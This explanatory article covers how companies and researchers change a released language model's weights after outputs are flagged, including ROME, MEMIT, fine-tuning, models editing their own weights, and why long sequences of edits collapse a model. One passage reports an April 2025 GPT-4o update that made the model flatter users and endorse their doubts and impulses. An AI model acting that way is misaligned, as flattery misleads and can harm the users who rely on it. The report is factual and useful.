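# Editing a released AI model's weights in response to flagged outputs, and how the risks compound

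## What does it mean to correct a released model by changing its weights?

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Correcting a released model by changing its weights means altering some of those numbers after people have begun to use it, so that it no longer produces an output that a user, a reviewer or an automatic check has marked as faulty. A company can also fix a released model without changing its weights, by blocking the bad answer with a filter or adding a written note to each question. Of these fixes, changing the weights alters the model most deeply and is usually the hardest to undo.

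### How companies normally build and release a model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At the start of training, a model completes it more or less at random. The training program shifts the weights slightly toward values that would have given a better guess, and repeats this over millions of sentences until the model produces likely words such as "right" or "around". Most problems with corrections arise because different responses depend on the same weights. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out that in most networks the response to any one input depends on all the weights, so a change meant for one response can spoil others.

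Normally the developer stops changing the weights before release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this process for an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. The developer trains it on code up to a cutoff date, freezes the weights, tests the frozen model for safety and ability, and releases it. Users then work with those same weights for months, and telling the model that it did well or badly doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, explains that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database, much as it would read an attached file. A large advantage of this arrangement is that users get the same weights that passed the tests.

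Developers do replace frozen models. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. (An update here means any change to a released model's weights, large or small.) Each major update combined many training adjustments into a single candidate model, which then went through automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users.

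### One flagged output, followed round the loop

A correction loop uses a model's outputs to guide changes to its weights. Suppose a bank uses a small model to sort customers' messages. A customer writes that a new card has not arrived, and the model files the message under stolen cards. The customer complains, a member of staff notices, or the mistake is caught by a detector, which is any automatic classifier, monitor or rule that picks out bad outputs. The output is then flagged, or marked as faulty.

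The flag alone does not include the right answer. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen, distinguishes two grades of feedback. The weaker is a sign of success, such as a customer confirming that the problem is solved or a reviewer signing off. The stronger is a correction, the verified right sequence of actions, which the agent receives only after it has failed. Somebody at the bank, or another model, has to supply the correction that this message belongs under deliveries.

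The bank's engineers then change the weights. They can make an edit, a small targeted change meant to correct this one behaviour, or they can collect the case with others and train the model further on all of them. Either way, they should test the altered model on both the flagged message and messages that the old model sorted correctly. This test is the update gate, and only a model that passes it should replace the one in service. A careful team also keeps a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the change.

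If the edited model's answer is also flagged, the next correction starts from the altered weights. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) defines the problem as a repeated process. At each mistake, the editing procedure takes the latest version of the model, the input and the correct answer, and returns a new version, which is the starting point for the next correction. This is called sequential editing, and any damage from one edit carries over to the next.

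The closest published design to the whole loop comes from a company called Fastino Labs. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, put a large language model in charge of repairing a small one. The large model receives a log of outputs that a human reviewer or another language model has judged to be failures. It sorts the failures into types, sends the small model extra inputs to confirm each weakness, and assembles a training set:

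- 40 to 60 percent correct examples, which here means the failures with their right answers
- 25 to 35 percent near misses, inputs that resemble a failed case but need a different answer
- 10 to 20 percent older training data, so that the small model does not forget what it knew

After retraining, the new version must pass a test on the failures and may get no more than two previously correct examples wrong.

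Atreja and colleagues tried this on seven simulated scenarios, with logs that grew noisier. The small model improved or stayed the same in all seven, while naive retraining, which skips the diagnosis and the checks, lowered performance by up to 43 points. In a separate trial on sorting messages by intent, a task similar to the bank's, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 99.3 percent. But the logs were synthetic and the "production-style" trials used public benchmark tasks. The results show that such a loop can work from end to end, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform with real customers.

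### How far to trust a flag

A detector can flag a good output, which is a false positive, or miss a faulty one, which is a false negative. People easily confuse two figures that describe false positives. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty.

When faults are rare, a detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the outputs it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and a detector finds 90 of them with a false positive rate of 2 percent. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,900 good outputs, which is 198. Only 90 of its 288 flags are correct, a precision of about 31 percent, so more than two thirds of the outputs it sends on for correction had no fault.

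The harm from a false positive depends on how the flag is used. A filter that acts on the flag withholds one answer from one user, but training on it changes the model itself and may alter its answers in conversations the detector never checked.

### Three places to put a correction

A filter sits outside the model. Sinitsin and colleagues described a crude version that engineers already used in 2020, a lookup table that overrides the model's output on known problem inputs but misses paraphrases of them. Companies now use classifiers, models trained to recognise whole categories of bad input or output. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists safety classifiers among the parts of its service that can change while a model's weights stay the same, and warns customers that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Engineers can undo a filter by switching it off. But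 because the filter doesn't change the model, the model will keep producing the bad answer, and the filter has to catch it every time.

A correction can be stored as text and given to a model along with the question. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example built around a frozen model that wrote step-by-step plans. One plan for a trip to the zoo allowed driving there and getting into the car to happen in either order. A user typed "Get in a car before driving", and the system stored the sentence. When a similar plan came up later, the system retrieved the sentence and passed it to a second model, which repaired the plan. Given the right feedback, this second model produced exactly the right repair 38 percent of the time, against 3.5 percent with no feedback. Reusing old feedback on new cases helped less, with a gain of up to 7 points in a controlled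 setting. Anyone can read the stored sentence to see what it does, and deleting it undoes the correction.

A model corrected in its weights doesn't need to look the correction up. It behaves differently on the flagged input and, if the correction generalises, on similar inputs. But the correction may not generalise. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models trained on invented facts, comparing them with the original model given the same fact in its prompt. Training on the bare statement taught the models to recite the fact more than to use it. The gap between reciting and using was 27.4 points, and it fell to 5.4 when the training data restated the fact in many different ways.

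Undoing a weight change is harder than deleting a sentence from a prompt. An engineer who kept a record of the exact change can subtract it, but any later edits were made to the changed model and may not suit the restored one. Going back to an old checkpoint is cleaner, but it also discards every good correction made since. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes changes somewhat easier to undo, because it trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen base model and an operator can detach them. Detaching them, however, removes all the changes they contain at once.

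OpenAI used two of these remedies in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Late on a Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took around 24 hours. This was an easy case because a good earlier version existed and the faulty update was only days old.

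### From one patch to a stream of errors

Early work on editing did not involve a loop of repeated corrections. Sinitsin and colleagues wanted an alternative to the lookup table and to retraining from scratch, which was reliable but took a lot of computation. They proposed preparing a network for later patches during its original training. They required that an edit work, take little computation, and leave unrelated behaviour alone, which they called locality. On a small image-recognition test, one edit to an ordinary network by the simplest method changed its overall error rate by 3.8 percentage points on average. A better editing method reduced that to 1.77, and preparing the network beforehand reduced it to 0.86. They measured 1,000 edits, but each was independent of the rest, and they state that their setup was not sequential, so readers can't tell from these figures what the thousandth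 edit in a row would do.

In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) recast correction as a task that lasts as long as a model is in use. The operator fixes each error as it appears, making hundreds or thousands of fixes to the same model. After every fix, the model should get the new case right, keep all the earlier fixes and behave as before on everything else. The researchers also used realistic errors, including 1,392 inaccurate sentences from machine-written biographies, whereas much of the earlier literature had used randomly flipped labels.

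Their own solution leaves the original weights untouched and adds a side memory of corrections, each tied to the model's internal activity on the input that caused the error. When a new input produces activity close enough to a stored case, the stored correction replaces the model's own result at one layer. Otherwise the model runs on its original weights alone. This resembles Tandon and colleagues' notebook of feedback, except that the entries are lists of numbers rather than sentences, so a person cannot check them by reading.

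Chatbot researchers reached a similar idea from a different starting point. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), on a small model that learns from user feedback while in use, traces its approach to systems that extracted new training examples from their own conversations.

### What is in service today

Companies could, in principle, change a model's weights at different speeds. They could make a single edit as soon as an output is flagged. They could do periodic retraining, where they collect feedback for weeks or months, then retrain, test and release the model. Or they could repeat that cycle every few hours, which is close to continuous training.

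OpenAI and Anthropic describe periodically retraining their general-purpose models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. Even if a user has opted out, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down may allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. The changed models then reach the public as named and dated releases, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists under July 9, 2026.

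Anthropic does not update the weights behind an existing model identifier, and an updated version gets a new one. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on consumer chats when users allow it and may train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The same page says it may also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve how it detects violations of its usage policy, including by training models for its safeguards team. A flag can therefore lead to a change in a detector without changing the model that produced the output.

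At least one company trains a specialized commercial model almost continuously. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass a set of tests. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Anthropic still promised fixed weights in its documentation in November 2026.

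Going by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts, single edits remain a research technique. Neither company describes patching a deployed model one flagged answer at a time, or changing its weights automatically when an output is flagged. The published systems closest to this, GRACE and Pioneer Agent, ran on small models and on errors that researchers had assembled for the purpose.

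## How does a single edit change the weights?

Let f be the model, x an input that it got wrong, and y the output it should have given. An editor is a procedure that takes f, x and y and returns a changed model, f′. In the bank example, x is the message about the missing card and y is the label "deliveries". The obvious demand is that f′(x) = y, but a model that answered "deliveries" to every message would meet it. Researchers therefore set three requirements, which *Transformer-Patcher* defines as follows:

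- Reliability: f′ gives y for the corrected input x.
- Generality: f′ also gives y for inputs equivalent to x, such as rewordings.
- Locality: f′ stays accurate on all other inputs.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds portability, the model's ability to use a new fact in further reasoning, such as answering the same question in reverse. It also defines locality differently, as giving the same output as before the edit, even if that output was wrong.

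Locality scores depend on how locality is defined. Many tests compare the edited model's answers with a fixed answer key. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 model on 2,000 questions from zsRE, a common question-answering test. Only about 33 percent of the model's answers agreed with the key, and even those almost never matched its exact wording. The researchers recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which needs no key and also detects small shifts.

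### Choosing a layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known editing method. In one of the paper's examples, an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers (a vector) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. To decide which part to edit, the researchers used a method they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same factual prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one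 internal vector to its value from the first run, to see how much of the right answer came back.

The noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts accounted for much more of the recovery at that token than attention did, so ROME edits a feed-forward part in a middle layer.

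Causal tracing doesn't prove that a fact is stored only in the location it identifies. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, trained three models on 1,000 corrections, changing a different part of the network each time. The models could learn the corrections almost perfectly through changes to nearly any part of any layer. The location had more effect on how well the corrections carried over to rewordings and how much general ability the models lost.

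### Computing the change

ROME treats one matrix in the chosen layer, W, as a store of keys and values. Multiplying W by a vector k (the key) gives the vector Wk (the value). In this example, the key represents the Space Needle, and the value encodes the information the model retrieves about it.

To find the key, the researchers put short random openings in front of the subject's name, run each text through the model, and average the vectors that reach W. They then search for a target value, v*, a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. The search uses gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in ordinary training, but changes only v*, not the weights. It also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the model's output about where the tower is but not about what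 it is.

A single formula then gives the change to the weights:

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- ΔW is the matrix to add to W.
- v* − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W returns now.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are a sample of the keys that the layer normally receives. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, or flips a matrix in the same way.
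- kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number that scales the change so that the new matrix returns exactly v* for k.

Many matrices would return v* for k. If W already fits its old key-value pairs as well as possible, this formula gives the one that changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by total squared error.

### A worked edit in two dimensions

Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. Let k = (1,0) and v* = (0,1). At present Wk = (1,0), so the gap is (−1,1). C⁻¹k is also (1,0), and the number under the line is 1. Writing matrices row by row:

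ΔW = [[−1,0],[1,0]]

W + ΔW = [[0,0],[1,1]]

The new matrix sends (1,0) to (0,1), as intended. But the edit also unintentionally changes the output for the key (0.6,0.8) from (0.6,0.8) to (0,1.4). This key points partly in the same direction as k, with an overlap of 0.6, so 0.6 of the correction is added to its output. The key (0,1) still returns (0,1) because it is at right angles to k.

C can reduce this damage when the editor knows which keys are common. C is the identity matrix if the sample contains (1,0) and (0,1) once each. If we add nine copies of (0.6,0.8) to that sample and repeat the edit, (0.6,0.8) now returns about (0.51,0.89), much closer to its old value. But (0,1), which the first edit left unchanged, now returns about (0.64,0.36), so protecting the common key has changed a rare one. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which gives more room to keep keys apart, but any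 key that overlaps with k after this adjustment will still get part of the correction.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on deliberately false statements, making each of 7,500 edits to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and for 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, where the old answer was still right, the old answer had the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing.

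ROME edits a fact in one direction only. If an edit teaches a model that the Space Needle is in a particular city, a separate edit is needed to teach it that the city's landmark is the Space Needle. The method also requires the mistake to have a subject, a relation and an object. The bank's misfiled message has no subject whose stored location or profession is wrong, so there is no obvious key to edit.

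### Many facts in one calculation

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to large batches in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their editor, MEMIT, finds a target for each fact and then solves for all of them together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the gaps between the wanted and current values. C₀ summarises the old keys, scaled by a number that sets how much they count relative to the new ones. ROME makes its one correction exact, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT would send (1,0) to (0.5,0.5), only halfway to the target. It would send the other key, (0.6,0.8), to (0.3,1.1), half the change ROME caused.

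MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Each layer's edit closes part of the remaining gap. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each step because changing one layer alters the input to later layers.

After MEMIT wrote 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J in one batch, the model gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the edited questions and 89.7 percent of their rewordings. With ROME, which had to make the same edits one after another, the figure for the edited questions was 21.0 percent, an early sign that repeated edits degrade a model. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly with MEMIT, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. This is limited evidence of locality, because the unedited model already got most of those questions wrong and had few right answers to lose.

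### Fine-tuning on the corrected example

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, and each small step makes the right answer y more likely for the input x. It needs only x and y, so it would work on the bank's message. Engineers can let it change every weight or only one layer. Training on the correction alone does nothing to protect the model's other answers, but engineers can add examples of good behaviour or a penalty for changing the model too much.

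Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer. Fine-tuning was just as reliable on the edited statements, and the edit carried over to 87.9 percent of rewordings. But the share of neighbouring subjects for which the model still rated the right answer more likely fell to 40.4 percent. After fine-tuning on the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model's output also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as studying the human mind.

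Yang and colleagues argue that researchers had been using fine-tuning badly. Editing studies usually had a model memorise one correction before moving on to the next, and later corrections overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as in normal training, raised a Llama 3 model's success rate on 1,000 zsRE corrections from 75.3 to 99.7 percent. Using several corrections in each training step also preserved more of the model's general ability. However, a team using this method must keep its old corrections and train on them again whenever new ones arrive.

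Learned editors such as MEND start by calculating the weight change that fine-tuning would make. A second network, trained on many sample edits, then converts this into the final weight change. A team therefore needs a collection of sample edits to train that network before it can make its first real edit.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning an edited model usually weakens its earlier edits. A team that edits its model and also periodically fine-tunes it can therefore undo corrections that had passed their tests.

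### Updates from preferences and ratings

Many flags come without a correct answer to train on. Preference training instead uses two answers to the same input and a judgement about which is better. It shifts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning can work with just a score for an answer the model produced itself. It makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Cursor uses reinforcement learning to update its Composer model.

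If a bank customer clicks thumbs down, training can make "stolen cards" a less likely label for that message, but the score doesn't identify "deliveries" as the correct one, so the model has to try other labels and receive scores for those too. Scores and preferences are more useful for qualities such as tone, where no single output is right. Both kinds of training usually draw on many examples and can change any weight the engineers haven't frozen, so they are a poor way to fix one fact without changing others.

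### Models that write their own edits

In November 2026, several research groups reported weight edits that language models had written in code. In this approach, called weight-space programming, a language model inspects a network's weights and writes the new numbers itself. ROME and MEMIT use gradient descent to find their target values.

*Edits Without Abilities* (2026) credits the term to Takehi and colleagues, who had a general-purpose language model edit a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Later analyses found that the score rose because the edit stopped the model from repeating itself in loops instead of finishing an answer. The edit seems to have let the model use an ability it already had. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) found that tiny edits made by gradient training also stop such loops.

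*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares edits with fine-tuning more directly, on six simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite or adding seven to a number. Edits written by four leading models brought average accuracy to between 88.5 and 93.0 percent, while fine-tuning all the weights on 16 examples per task brought it to 86.5 percent. Nearly all of fine-tuning's shortfall came from adding seven. On the other five tasks it averaged 90.3 percent, within the range of the model-written edits.

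In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 models edit their own weights. Each session began with the model's graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could then write code to change its weights, read its own internal vectors, and run paired tests of the old and new weights on the same problems with the same random seeds. The software blocked all gradient training. In one early session, the 27-billion-weight model compared its finished answers with those that hit the length limit and found a direction in which their internal vectors differed. It then reduced what layer 8 adds along that direction by 5 percent. Like a ROME edit, this is a rank-one change, but it doesn't need a subject's key to trigger it, so it can affect any input. The model's score on new problems rose by 1.1 percentage points.

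For the next eight sessions, the researchers added a check. They tested each finished edit on 256 reserved problems and showed the model the result, and the model then had to submit or withdraw the edit. It submitted three. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, these edits raised accuracy from 57.2 percent by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, and fewer answers then reached the length limit. The check predicted the size of the gain poorly, showing a 2.5-point improvement for both the best and the worst of the three edits, although it allowed much shorter answers than the final test. Every session started from the original weights, so the results don't show what would happen if the model kept editing its own edits.

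Smaller models did badly at the same task. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve any of its test problems. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5 percent to zero.

Fan and colleagues also overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion model with noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5 percent to zero. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 33 percent, while the change to the damaged matrix alone raised it to 55 percent.

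## Why do models break down after many successive edits?

ROME's formula protects a sample of the keys that the original model receives, but not the corrections made since. Damage can therefore build up over successive edits until the model collapses, meaning it loses general ability and often its earlier corrections. Two edits to a two-dimensional matrix show how this begins.

### A second edit undoes part of the first

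The first edit in the two-dimensional example produced the matrix [[0,0],[1,1]]. The corrected key (1,0) now returns (0,1), but the output for (0.6,0.8) has moved from (0.6,0.8) to (0,1.4). Suppose a user flags this new fault. The editor applies the same formula, with k = (0.6,0.8) and v* = (0.6,0.8). C is still the identity matrix and k has length 1, so the change is the gap multiplied by k:

v* − Wk = (0.6,0.8) − (0,1.4) = (0.6,−0.6)

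ΔW = [[0.36,0.48],[−0.36,−0.48]]

W + ΔW = [[0.36,0.48],[0.64,0.52]]

The key (0.6,0.8) returns its old output again, so the second edit would pass a test of its own correction. But (1,0) now returns (0.36,0.64) instead of (0,1). The two keys overlap by 0.6, so 0.6 of the second correction also applies to (1,0) and undoes more than a third of the first correction. The output for (0,1), which nobody flagged, has changed from (0,1) to (0.48,0.52).

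If the two edits are repeated in turn, each round leaves 36 percent of the previous error, and the matrix approaches [[0,0.75],[1,0.25]], which satisfies both corrections. Solving for both corrections together gives this matrix in one step. However, the matrix now maps (0,1) to (0.75,0.25), which is further from the original output than before. Two corrections completely determine a two-dimensional matrix. A real layer has far more capacity, but new corrections share it with everything the model learned in training.

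*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) measured this interference over a stream of edits to full-sized models that handle both images and text. Early edits changed a varied set of coordinates, while later ones kept changing the same small set. These later changes were mostly in the same direction, so they added up instead of cancelling, and the model gradually lost its earlier corrections.

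### How researchers found collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited the same model repeatedly, whereas most earlier studies had tested edits one at a time. They drew four random sets of 1,000 statements from CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. No subject appeared twice in a set, so no edit was meant to overwrite another. As the edits accumulated, they tested the latest edit, facts about neighbouring subjects, and all the earlier edits. They also tested the model on four tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, such as judging whether a review is positive.

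GPT-J degraded in two phases as ROME edits accumulated. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier corrections, gave worse answers about neighbouring subjects and did worse on GLUE. Then it broke down abruptly, after about 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample. It lost most of its earlier corrections and could no longer do the GLUE tasks, and new edits began to fail.

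A single edit, which Gupta and colleagues called a disabling edit, could trigger the breakdown. On average, the edited layer was about 400 times further from its original weights after a disabling edit than after a normal one. Ren and colleagues cite later work from 2024 that also traced ROME's collapses to excessively large weight changes. An operator who tests the model after every edit could catch a disabling edit and go back to the last checkpoint, but the slow decline before it doesn't come from any single edit that could be removed.

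Other editing methods failed in different ways. The learned editor MEND could not make repeated edits reliably, and the model forgot earlier edits almost at once. Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on how far its weights could move, kept working for new corrections, but the model retained only a handful of old ones at any time. The model's GLUE scores fell steadily, without the sudden drop seen with ROME.

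### Growing weights

The weights of an edited layer often grow as edits accumulate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tracked the L2 norm of one matrix in GPT-J while MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits. This norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, rose from 105.5 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and ended at 20,947, almost 200 times its starting value.

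The sum of the entries' absolute sizes grew less than sixfold over the same edits. Both figures can be correct only if most of the growth is in a small share of the entries. Each layer's output is added to a running total shared by all the layers, so a few enormous weights can outweigh the rest of the model whenever an input activates them.

The rate of growth depends on how the editing method handles earlier edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved worst-case limits for three cases. The limit rises linearly with the number of edits if the method ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically if it protects their keys. It doesn't rise if each step produces the same solution as making all the edits at once.

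### Damage to the strongest directions

Size alone doesn't explain which abilities a model loses. Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of a weight matrix that matter most to general ability, using singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a number σ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction u. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values.

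The researchers rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of a Llama 3 model using only the components with the largest singular values. Components that made up 5 percent of the sum of all singular values recovered about 62.6 percent of the model's original performance on four GLUE tasks. Guessing may account for some of this, because these tasks offer only two or three answers.

They then divided the directions into ten groups, from strongest to weakest, and added the same total amount of random noise to one group at a time. Noise in the two strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the three weakest had little effect. The strong groups contain fewer directions, so each direction in them received more noise, which probably exaggerates the difference.

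A third experiment used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to the same model in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and GLUE scores were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10, and were near zero by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. This timing suggests that the rotation may have contributed to the collapse, but the overall similarity between the old and new dominant parts fell sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. The rotation could therefore be a symptom of the collapse as well as a cause.

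#### Testing the explanation with REVIVE

If damage to the dominant directions causes collapse, protecting them should prevent it. Zhang and colleagues built a filter called REVIVE that can be added to an existing editor. It expresses each proposed change in terms of the original matrix's directions:

ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ

The number αᵢⱼ measures how strongly the change maps input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ. REVIVE sets αᵢⱼ to zero if either direction is among the dominant ones, then applies the rest of the change.

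Suppose W is [[10,0],[0,1]] and REVIVE protects the stronger direction. It then keeps only the bottom-right number of any proposed change. An edit to the key (1,0) would do nothing, because that key lies entirely along the protected direction. An edit can work only if part of its key lies along weaker directions, and even then it can change the output only along weaker directions.

Most keys in a real model seem to leave enough room. After 10,000 zsRE edits in rounds of 100, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT alone gave the corrected answer 0.08 percent of the time. Adding REVIVE raised that to 83.45 percent. On GLUE, models edited with MEMIT fell almost to zero after 3,000 edits, and those edited with AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, collapsed after 8,000. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86 percent of their original GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. In tests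 of up to 20,000 CounterFact edits, adding REVIVE raised the editors' success scores by an average of 75 percent.

These results are better evidence than the rotation measurements because the researchers changed one thing and the collapse largely went away. They don't completely separate the effect of an update's direction from the effect of its size, though. REVIVE removes part of every update, which also makes the updates smaller, and it held the norm of the GPT-J matrix to 163. Even with REVIVE, the share of cases in which Llama 3 preferred the right answer for neighbouring subjects fell from 89.7 percent before any CounterFact edits to 62.2 percent after 10,000 edits by MEMIT.

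### Distortion in the weakest directions

Ren and colleagues look for the weakness in the model's hidden states, the vectors its layers produce, rather than its weights. They fed 100,000 pieces of text to several models and measured how much the hidden states varied in each direction. In layer 20 of a Llama 3.1 model, the largest singular value of the hidden states was 75 million times the smallest. The model normally produces almost no signal along the weakest directions, so even a tiny shift there is large by comparison.

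They express the comparison as a ratio:

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

- cₖ is how far an edit shifts the hidden state along direction k.
- σₖ is the singular value for that direction in the unedited model, and n is the number of samples, so σₖ/√n is the typical size of the signal there.

An edit might shift the hidden state by 0.01 along each of two directions. If the typical signal is 10 along the first, R (the ratio of shift to signal) is 0.001 and the shift hardly matters, but if the typical signal is 0.001 along the second, R is 10 and the shift is much larger than the signal.

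#### Adding up the changes over T edits

The total shift after T edits is the sum of the shifts from each one. In the worst case, every edit pushes a weak direction the same way by about the same amount, and the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits:

R after T edits ≈ T × R after one edit

If each edit gives an R of 0.02 and all edits push in the same direction, fifty edits make the distortion as large as the normal signal. Edits that push in random directions would partly cancel, so the total distortion would grow roughly with the square root of the number of edits. The edits in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* tended to push in the same direction, so real sequences can be closer to the worst case than to the random one.

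The linear law also assumes that editing leaves the original model's directions unchanged. Ren and colleagues tested this by comparing the directions before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means aligned and 0 means at right angles. With ROME, the ten strongest directions in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 scored 0.971 after 10 edits, 0.274 after 20 and 0.029 after 50. The share of corrections the model got right fell too, from 73 percent to 43 and then 2 percent.

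Once the directions have moved, the sum of the shifts is still correct, but measuring it along the original directions no longer shows how badly the model's signals are distorted. A later edit may be small along the old weak direction but large along a new one. The weaker directions usually drift first. After all of AlphaEdit's edits, the ten strongest directions still scored 0.962, but the top 200 scored only 0.067.

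#### How far the theory explains collapse

A high R indicates a structural risk, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't mean that a model is about to fail. After a single ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit, R already exceeded 1 for 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in several layers of Llama 3.1, and the model still worked. Ren and colleagues also found that higher R correlated with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, but damage and R both tend to grow with the number of edits, so the correlation is little evidence that one causes the other. For AlphaEdit the correlation was weak.

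Some of the measurements are also odd. In five layers of Llama 3.1, the three editors produced the same average shift to two decimal places, which is surprising if the edits caused it. In Llama 2 13B, the alignment of the ten strongest directions under ROME was 0.999 after seven edits, 0.008 after eight and 0.992 after ten. Ren and colleagues describe their framework as a hypothesis that further work could disprove, and it seems right to treat it as one.

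REVIVE's success is some evidence against this theory. REVIVE restricts every change to the weaker output directions of the weight matrix. The layer's hidden states should often vary least in these directions, so the theory predicts the greatest distortion there, yet the models kept most of their GLUE performance. The weaker directions match the directions of least variation only approximately, because the match depends on the inputs. Still, distortion in the weak directions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the evidence for damage to the dominant directions is stronger.

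### Successive edits to models that write code

Most of these experiments edited facts. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) instead taught code-writing models about changes to Python functions. This is a more practical kind of correction because software changes constantly. The researchers invented the changes so that the models could not have seen them in training. One renamed "tuple" to "create_tuple", another swapped the order of a function's arguments, and another made "max" return a position as well as a value.

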